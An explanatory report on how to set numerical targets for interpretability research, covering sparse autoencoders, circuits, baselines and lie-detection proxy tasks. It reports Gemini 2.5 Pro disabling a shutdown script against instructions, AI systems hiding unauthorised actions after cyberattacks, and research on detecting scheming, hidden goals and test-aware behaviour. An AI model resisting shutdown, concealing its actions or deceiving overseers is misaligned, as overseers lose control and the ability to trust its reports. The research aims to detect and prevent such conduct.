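# Quantitative targets for progress in interpretability research

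## What interpretability research produces and what a numerical target must state

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious form, tries to identify the actual steps of the computation. The field exists because developers design a language model's training procedure, but that procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's billions of numerical parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

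People who fund interpretability research or plan to rely on it need a way to tell whether it is advancing. A few organisations have set goals, such as Anthropic's aim that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Putting a number on such a goal requires knowing what the research produces and what would count as getting it right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can at least be tested, in which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it.

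### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the running list instead of overwriting it, so at any depth:

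list after layer *n* = starting list + everything the attention parts and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs again.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers with a copy of the model can record every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers are unlabeled, and most of the work is finding out what they represent.

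### Superposition and features

A neuron is a unit inside an MLP whose output is one number. In large language models, a typical neuron is active for several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Some neurons are active for only one concept, but they seem to be rare. Researchers therefore generally cannot interpret an activation one number at a time, as they could if one neuron were active only on text about dogs and another only on mentions of the colour blue.

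The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In one example, a network must squeeze five input quantities into two numbers and then recover them. When all five are usually present, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. It starts to store the others as well when each quantity is usually absent.

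Overlap between directions causes little error as long as the quantities they represent are rarely present together. For example, five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart. If only the first quantity is present, at strength 1, its two neighbours give a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two farther directions give a negative one. The network can remove both errors by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything below zero to zero. If instead both neighbours are present and the first quantity is not, the false readings in the first direction add up to 0.62, and half of that remains after the subtraction.

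It is still a hypothesis that superposition is the main reason neurons in large language models mix concepts. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can mix concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Whatever the cause, researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept. The strength of a good candidate should predict when the concept is present, and changing that strength should change the model's behaviour accordingly. To find features, researchers usually train a sparse dictionary, a set of directions learned so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation. These directions are also called features, whether or not the model computes with them.

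### Circuits and ablation

Features describe what a model represents at one point, and circuits describe how it gets from one point to the next. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out one behaviour. One well-studied behaviour is continuing repeated text, such as predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. Researchers traced this behaviour in a small transformer to two attention components in successive layers. The earlier one records at each token which token came before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". The later one, working at the second B, finds the position with that record and promotes C as the next token.

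Claims of this kind rest on intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component or replaces its value and observes what changes. The size of the effect is a simple difference:

effect of a component = score of the intact model − score of the model with the component ablated

The score might be the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt, and the choice affects the result. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the last option with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If an activation copied from the second prompt into the first moves the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about the country. The swap does not test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

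All this requires access to the model's parameters and activations, known as white-box access. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and examine outputs. Black-box testing takes fewer resources, covers far more behaviour, and is enough for many purposes, but it has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them in different ways, one of which fails on new inputs. Second, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer is also black-box work, because that reasoning is an output.

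### Why there is usually no answer key

In most of machine learning, a score compares a system's output with a known correct answer, such as the label a person gave a picture. No such answer is known for what a large model is computing. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues had to invent their input quantities, and they offered three working definitions of a feature because they were not confident in any single one. Researchers do know part of the answer when they compile a known program into the parameters of a small network or deliberately train a fault into a larger one. They can then check whether a method recovers what they put there, but success on such models may not carry over to models that nobody designed by hand.

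Without an answer key, it is hard to tell a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which reproduces what the model does, including under intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper collects similar cases from AI, in which common interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

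Better statistics would remove some of these errors. According to the same paper, a deeper difficulty is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. This can happen because of redundancy. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, an experimenter who ablates one sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Even networks trained on a single mathematical task have been hard to explain. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm such networks had learned for group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic), a second team found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete and replaced them with a broader account.

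Some researchers respond by assessing methods against scientific standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judges that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders (the usual kind of sparse dictionary), meets all three standards. This gives reviewers a useful checklist, but not a number that can rise from year to year.

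### The parts of a usable target

George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme, and the agency still uses them. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* begins with the objective, to be stated without jargon, then covers current practice and its limits, the new idea, who would care, the risks, the cost and the duration. The last question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

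For an interpretability project this is the hardest of the eight, because an exam needs marking and the field has no answer key. A team can still set one if it says exactly what it will count. Here is an invented example:

> By 31 December 2028, investigators using our method will correctly name the hidden fault in at least 30 of 40 models prepared by an outside team. Investigators with only black-box access will attempt the same 40 models, and we expect them to name the fault in about 20. The outside team will mark all answers.

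The example specifies a quantity, a set of cases, a baseline, a threshold, a date and a judge. If any of these were missing, two honest readers could disagree about whether the team had succeeded.

The quantity comes first because interpretability methods have different products, each with its own measures. Besides dictionaries and circuits, researchers produce written descriptions of features and attribution graphs, which show for one prompt which features influenced which others and the output. To draw such a graph they usually build a replacement model, a copy of the model in which some layers give way to transcoders (sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input). The main candidates for a target are these:

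| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Share of an activation's variance that a sparse dictionary fails to reproduce |
| Loss recovered | Share of the model's prediction quality that survives when an approximation replaces the original part, relative to deleting the part |
| Explanation score | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active |
| Circuit faithfulness | How closely a circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour |
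| Replacement-model error | How much of an attribution graph depends on what the transcoders failed to reconstruct |
| Prompt coverage | Share of a defined set of prompts on which a method gives a satisfactory explanation |
| Gain on practical tasks | Improvement over a simpler method at a job such as detecting harmful requests |
| Planted problems found | Share of deliberately trained-in faults that investigators identify |
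| Contribution to audits | What white-box work adds to the findings about a released model |

These numbers measure different things. Barez and colleagues group the field's measures into five categories: whether a method attributes behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether its findings are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. A method can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, a dictionary may reproduce activations closely but in a way that has little to do with the model's own computation. A team that reports close reproduction as evidence that the dictionary captures that computation has not measured what it claims.

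A score also applies only to the cases on which it was measured. On its public leaderboard for programs that detect hidden faults in models, the US standards agency NIST warns that the results indicate performance on the specific dataset tested, not the general quality of a detector. The risk of overgeneralizing is greater in interpretability because authors often present examples on which their method worked without saying how many they tried. A target should therefore name the models and the prompts, or the rule for drawing them, before anyone applies the method. Negative findings should likewise state what was searched. Others can check the claim "We found no circuit for deception among the top tenth of components by importance", but that search would not justify concluding that the model has no such circuit.

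Heilmeier's question about current practice supplies the baseline, the simpler method that a result must beat to count as progress. The right baseline depends on the claim. A team that says its features are meaningful can compare them with single neurons, random directions, or features found by the same method in a network with random parameters. A team that says looking inside a model is worth the effort has to compare its results with those of people who did not look inside. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, asked for the second kind of comparison in its 2026 call for interpretability proposals, which offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods of detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. It wanted tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the model's parameters.

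That call set no numerical threshold. The funder wrote that "signs of meaningful progress" might lead to a much larger investment, and its reluctance to be more exact is understandable. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their own framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need to be calibrated by experiment. There is no theoretical basis for treating a circuit that accounts for 80 per cent of a behaviour as understood and one that accounts for 70 per cent as not understood. A count of problems found is easier to interpret, but the number of cases limits which thresholds make sense. In the invented example, the gap between 30 and 20 out of 40 is 25 percentage points. If each attempt is an independent trial, the 95 per cent margin of error on that gap is about 20 points either way, so the exam is just large enough to distinguish the method from its baseline. With ten models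 and the same success rates, the margin would be about 41 points, which is too wide to distinguish them.

Models and black-box methods change quickly, so a target should state whether the baseline is the one available at the start or the best one available on the target date. The second makes the target harder to meet and its result more informative. A date several years away also calls for Heilmeier's mid-term exam. UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, a guide for grant applicants, distinguishes progress checks from the final assessment of success. A smaller copy of the final exam may be a poor progress check, as the ten-model case shows. Our imaginary team might do better to test an earlier step that the final result depends on, such as whether the method finds the same features when the team repeats it from a different random start.

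Finally, a numerical target must state who judges the results. Researchers who choose the cases, run the method and mark the answers have many chances to favour themselves without meaning to. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, separated these roles in its programme on hidden faults in AI models, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of teams that built detectors and another, from NIST and several research laboratories, that tested them. According to *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), developers submitted their detectors as packaged software, and the organisers ran them on data the developers had never seen and posted the scores publicly. Schmidt Sciences has described a similar competition, in which blue teams must uncover deceptive behaviours in language models without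 knowing in advance what they are. Under its 2026 call for proposals, however, grantees submit interim and final reports and meet programme officers, and the funder says these meetings are not evaluative.

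## Choosing what the number should stand for

Anyone setting a target for interpretability research has to choose between two aims before choosing a metric. One is to reverse-engineer a model, which means recovering nearly all of its computation in a form people can read. The other is to help solve a specific safety problem, such as detecting lies, and to understand only as much of the model as that requires. Since 2025, two leading company teams have moved from reverse engineering towards usefulness, and their reasons affect which numbers are worth tracking.

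### What success means under each aim

In software, reverse engineering means working backwards from a program's compiled form, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read, to readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the blogger testingthewaters (2026), recalls that a 2021 paper proposed doing the same with language models. The hope was to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

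Fully successful interpretability would let investigators rule out problems as well as find them. If they had explained everything a model computes and found no mechanism for deceiving users, they could conclude that the model has none. Metrics for this aim, such as reconstruction error and circuit faithfulness, measure how much of the model an explanation covers and how accurately. Any shortfall from 100 per cent matters, because a mechanism for deception could be in the unexplained part.

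Coverage and accuracy are not enough, because a complete copy of the model reproduces its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. For this reason, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, describes progress as finding circuits that are increasingly simple and rigorously faithful. A target based on this would set a required level of faithfulness and measure the size of the smallest circuit that meets it.

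The newest case for reverse engineering is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they stand, even in models with trillions of parameters. Its clearest figure is for the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The evidence is thinner for very large language models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that Goodfire says its figures come from "preliminary audits" and calls its only graph from a trillion-parameter model "a hand-picked slice".

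If the finding holds up, the share of interpretable neurons could become a simple headline number for this aim, but it wouldn't show that anyone understands how the neurons work together. Another Goodfire result is also hard to convert into a degree of understanding. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That suggests most of the computation runs through few neurons at a time, but a small average increase in error could hide a large one on the rare inputs that matter for safety.

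Under the second aim, success means that people do a job better with a method than without it. The metrics compare the success rate at that job, such as the share of lies a detector catches, with that of the best simpler method. They don't cover the rest of the model. In a companion to its main statement of this approach, Google DeepMind contrasts "narrow incrimination" with "universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security vulnerability into important code, investigators can gather evidence on whether it was scheming or confused on that occasion without proving that it never schemes. The team considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it looks for narrower problems like this.

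The choice of aim depends on the decision the number will inform. Partial understanding may be enough to explain a known incident or improve a monitor. Assurance that a model has no dangerous mechanism at all requires something close to reverse engineering the model, and a high score on a practical task does not provide that assurance.

### From a goal to a number

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, is the main statement of the second approach. The team had previously pursued near-complete reverse engineering and now considers it far out of reach. One obstacle is that current models write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, which makes the algorithm much more complicated than predicting a single token. Another is self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, obscuring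 what it did. The team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks than by lowering their reconstruction error. The team wants the field to treat reverse engineering as one bet among several and judge it by the same practical results as everything else, but does not call it useless or impossible.

Google DeepMind's framework begins with a North Star, the team's term for a stepping-stone goal on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) turning out well. Such goals usually concern future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that stands in for the goal. The team tests each candidate by asking whether researchers who succeeded at it would believe they had made progress towards the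 North Star. The team thinks lowering reconstruction error fails this test, because they see no clear goal that a lower error would help reach.

Lie detection shows how the steps fit together. The broad aim is to catch an AI that schemes against its developers, and one North Star for that aim is to detect deception in future systems. As a proxy task, Google DeepMind suggests detecting lies that today's models tell in natural settings, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests. Researchers first have to collect such cases and establish that the model was lying rather than mistaken. The team considers this difficult enough that a researcher could reasonably postpone the project until better examples exist.

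To get from the proxy task to a number, imagine that a team has collected 100 lies and 1,000 honest reports. It adjusts a white-box detector so that it wrongly flags no more than 10 of the honest reports, then counts the lies it catches:

detection rate = lies flagged ÷ all lies, with false alarms held at 1 per cent

The detector catches 80 of the 100. The baseline, a second language model that reads only the transcripts, catches 76 at the same false-alarm rate.

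Whether catching 80 of the 100 lies should change anyone's mind about future systems depends on what kind of lies they are. Google DeepMind warns that a detector might respond only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and miss strategic deception. Suppose that 75 of the 100 lies came with such an admission in the model's written reasoning, and that both methods caught 74 of them. Of the other 25, the detector caught 6 and the baseline 2. These 25 lies are the most similar to the cases the North Star is about, but they are too few to show which method is better at catching them. The team should next collect more lies without admissions and set its target as a detection rate on those alone.

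The danger here is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal and to replace it when it does. An organisation that has published a dated target is less free to replace its proxy, because it would no longer be using the test it announced. It can reduce the problem by having outsiders select new cases for the final assessment.

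Once the task is fixed, the team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words. Two simple white-box methods are probing, which trains a small classifier on activations, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The team recommends developing something more elaborate only after these have failed, partly because sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods on several of its practical tasks.

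One of the team's own investigations used only the simplest methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut the model down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. Google DeepMind adds that the research group Palisade later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with such a statement, so the explanation may not apply to every model. For Gemini, the change from occasional resistance to none was a measurable test of whether confusion explained the behavior, and it required no access to the model's internals.

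Other projects begin with curiosity about a model and no proxy task. Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit for these in advance. The team aims for two weeks, or longer if experiments are slow, and suggests talking to someone outside the project when the time is up. By then the researchers should have found a task that tests what they think they have learned, even if they chose it after the fact. If they have not, they can extend the exploration once, for another fixed period, before moving on.

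A project that the team supervised shows what such a late test can look like. Two researchers compared a reasoning model, which had learned to work through problems in writing, with the base model from which its developers had made it. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not know when to. They let the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and this hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result fits a simple formula:

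share of the gap recovered = (hybrid score − base score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base score)

This number measures understanding, and it would have made no sense as a target before the researchers noticed the pattern.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked towards fully decomposing models into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main applications are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, including descriptions more abstract than individual components.

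One reason is that safety work already needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. A second is a concern that black-box monitoring will become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

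A team that promises to beat black-box monitors by 20 percentage points could succeed because those monitors got worse, even if its own method did not improve. It should therefore report both detection rates as well as the gap. Success in incident investigations is harder to quantify, because the investigations are few and nobody knows the true cause in advance. One possible measure is how often a proposed cause passes an intervention test like the one on Gemini, in which removing the supposed cause removed the behaviour.

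### Whether metrics should direct research

Both companies now want research to connect with practical results, but they disagree about whether a score should also decide what researchers work on. In 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for metrics in a post titled "Towards alignment auditing as a numbers-go-up science". Alignment auditing is the search for hidden goals and similar faults in a model. Marks proposed using auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate other models, and measuring alignment auditing by their win rate, the share of test models in which they find the fault.

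In this account, without an agreed metric, researchers learn little from a finished project beyond how well other people receive the paper. A few prominent figures end up deciding what is worth studying, newcomers do not know where to start, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money. One supporter added that safety research is hard to verify, so without a shared test, outsiders have to trust the same experts whose judgement they want to check.

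Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied that these supposed defects are normal in a young science that is making progress. He argued that scientists should get feedback from reality by testing predictions, and that disagreement about which ideas are promising lets them pursue different ones. The larger a discovery, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Predicting what evolution would explain in biology, for example, was about as hard as arriving at the theory. Ngo thinks that if physicists after Galileo had organised their work around a number, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered. On this view, a bad metric is worse than none, because junior researchers learn to optimise someone else's proxy instead of trying to understand the problem.

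Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said the proposal was for one particular measure, not for metrics in general. The measure was meant to be general enough for everyone in auditing to work on and gradual enough to show progress over many years, and Marks asked critics to say what was wrong with it. Marks also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. The example supports using a number to confirm a theory more than using one to find a theory, and Marks accepted that researchers may not know which problem an insight solves until they have the insight.

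Another commenter objected to the particular measure. Even if auditors found the planted fault every time, this person would hesitate to call a new model safe just because it had passed the same audit. Natural faults may be of a kind that current methods cannot detect, and a model working against its overseers would exploit those gaps. This criticism would apply even if metrics were generally good for science, and answering it requires evidence about how planted faults compare with natural ones.

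Ngo raised the broader objection again under Google DeepMind's post, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they expected to produce results within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists precedents from interpretability itself, in which findings about how networks work later led to better models. One such finding, the two-step mechanism for continuing repeated text, helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. The list shows that research into mechanisms can be useful in unexpected places, but it can't show how often this happens because it leaves out the projects that produced nothing useful.

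Google DeepMind concedes that the objection might be right and that some of the field should do undirected research, though its members disagree about how much. They argue that, at the margin, more researchers should choose directed work, because curiosity-driven work is what many most enjoy and so attracts more people than its value justifies. They add that persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great, and that a two-week limit is only a point at which to decide consciously whether to continue. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

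The available headcounts loosely fit the claim about imbalance. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These figures predate Anthropic's announcement and do not show how many of the reverse engineers already test their findings on practical tasks.

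Practical metrics may also displace understanding, even among people who value both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two ways to score progress, by what researchers learn about a model and by how much they improve a chosen result, and warns that people who try to use both tend to end up using only the second. A method can reduce deception on a test without teaching anyone how the model works. A funder who cares about understanding should therefore set a separate target for it, such as how accurately researchers predict the effects of interventions they have not yet tried.

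Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic draws on both sides. Google DeepMind says the team picks an interesting question, explores it freely, and uses objective tasks to check the answer at the end. Lindsey doesn't find such tasks particularly helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. One project began by asking what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, consists of inside the model. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They needed this direction before they could ask a measurable question, which was whether holding it at a high value makes the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

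Optimising for a result can make it invalid as a measurement. Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested, to see how often it would then misbehave. If they had chosen the steering direction that produced the most misbehaviour, the rate would have reflected their choice as well as the model's tendencies. They could safely optimise the steering to suppress the recognition, but not to raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour.

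Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this kind of work but doubts that most researchers can copy it, because the group has excellent judgement and is among the first to examine each new Anthropic model. Setting a public target is also difficult because researchers who choose the final task after making a discovery can choose one that the discovery will pass. A funder can avoid this by fixing the final task at the start and letting researchers explore freely until they are tested on it, but the funder will then learn late if the exploration has failed.

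## Measuring how well a sparse dictionary reproduces activations

Researchers can compute a sparse dictionary's reconstruction error automatically, without choosing a practical task or asking anyone to judge an explanation. This makes it a convenient score, and several teams have worked hard to lower it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to study. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

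strength of feature *i* = max(0, encoder weights of *i* · activation + bias of *i*)

reconstruction = constant + sum over all features of (strength of *i* × direction of *i*)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Taking the maximum with zero turns off any feature whose result is negative.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, so the network could reproduce the activation by using a large share of them at once. That would not simplify anything. Training therefore penalises the use of features as well as errors:

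training loss = squared distance from activation to reconstruction + λ × sum of all strengths

The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty also makes the active features too weak. For example, if a dictionary has a single feature whose correct strength is 1, and λ is also 1, an exact reconstruction has an error of 0 and a penalty of 1. At half the correct strength, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, and this total of 0.75 is the lowest possible. Training therefore settles on a strength of 0.5, even though a perfect reconstruction was possible.

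To remedy this, they computed whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and penalised only the former. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) dropped the penalty altogether. Its TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features in advance.

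### Error and sparsity together

The size of the raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a dictionary that always outputs the mean activation:

unexplained variance = average squared distance from activation to reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from activation to the mean activation

variance explained = 1 − unexplained variance

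If the average squared distance between activations and their mean is 50, and the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions is 10, the dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variance and leaves 20 per cent unexplained. Papers often call this normalised squared error the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

The usual measure of sparsity is L0:

L0 = average number of features with a non-zero strength per token

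In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained Anthropic's best-known dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, which are typical values.

Reconstruction error and L0, the number of active features, mean little on their own, because a researcher can improve either by worsening the other. Reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. Researchers therefore train dictionaries at several levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. The best available combinations form a frontier, and a new method counts as an improvement if it reaches a lower error at the same L0 or the same error at a lower L0.

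*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, ByteDance, November 2026) compares four cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries whose features write to all later layers, trained on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The four differ in how they choose which features are active. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and turns the feature off below it. Per-Layer TopK allows ten active features in each of the 36 layers, while Cross-Layer TopK allows the same total of 360 but picks the strongest features across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a training batch and switches to fixed thresholds after training.

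| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | not given |

Cross-Layer TopK has less error than JumpReLU and uses fewer active features. It also has slightly less error than Per-Layer TopK at the same L0. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has more error than Cross-Layer TopK but uses fewer features, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is better. Comparing them would require training both at the same L0.

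The dictionaries must also be the same size. Choosing one feature out of 32,768 conveys 15 bits of information, and choosing one out of 16 million conveys about 24, so a larger dictionary can describe an activation more exactly with the same number of active features. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary of unlimited size could store a separate feature for every possible activation and reproduce each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, but reveal no structure.

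The number of features can be misleading because some are dead, meaning they never activate over a large sample of text. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the 34 million features were dead, leaving about 12 million. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features by changing how the dictionary is initialised and adding a loss term that puts dead features to use.

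### Loss recovered and its reference point

An error in an activation can affect the model's predictions much more or much less than its size suggests. To measure this effect, researchers splice the dictionary into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction instead of the original activation, and check how much worse the model predicts text. They usually measure prediction quality by the model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

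Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale between the intact model and one in which the experimenter has ablated the layer:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with dictionary − loss of intact model) ÷ (loss with layer ablated − loss of intact model)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the spliced model 3.2. Setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 10.0, and setting it to its mean raises it to 5.0. The same dictionary then has two scores:

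with zero as the reference: 1 − 0.2 ÷ 7.0 = 97 per cent

with the mean as the reference: 1 − 0.2 ÷ 2.0 = 90 per cent

The choice of reference for calculating loss recovered has changed the apparent shortfall from 3 per cent to 10 per cent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the model's loss when the activations are replaced with zeros. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream, which carries activations between layers, damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. A team that sets a target for loss recovered should therefore name the reference and publish the losses so that readers can calculate either version.

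Gao and colleagues preferred to ask how much training the damage undoes. Developers know roughly how a model's loss falls as they spend more computing power on training, so they can look up the amount that would have produced a model as weak as the spliced one:

compute-equivalent score = compute needed to reach the loss of the spliced model ÷ compute used to train the intact model

In the example above, if it takes ten times as much compute to get from a loss of 3.2 to 3.0, the score is 10 per cent. OpenAI reported the same score in 2024 for its dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. With the dictionary in place, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered with zero as the reference.

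The lower figure is a much better measure of the damage, because late in training a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute. The team replaced the activations at only one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI had explained a tenth of GPT-4. Most of the computation before and after that point remained unexplained. Outsiders would struggle to calculate this score for a commercial model, since it depends on the developer's own record of loss against compute.

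Loss and variance explained can respond differently to the same change. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., Alibaba, 2026) reports both for dictionaries trained on three Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, doubling the target number of active features (L0) from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally brought the model's loss closer to normal. Judged by variance alone, the extra features would have seemed nearly useless.

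### When one direction dominates the average

Variance explained gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can be almost the same whatever the text is about, so reproducing them well reveals little about what the model represents.

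Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a simple correction. If a dictionary reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, nearly all its error lies elsewhere:

unexplained variance outside the dominant direction ≈ total unexplained variance ÷ (1 − dominant direction's share of the variance)

If one dominant direction holds 90 per cent of the variance, a reported error of 2 per cent equals 20 per cent of the remaining variance. The effect was far larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The headline error was therefore too small by a factor of about 890. Published dictionaries have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set for its Gemma models, the error outside the dominant direction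 is about 2.1 times the total error.

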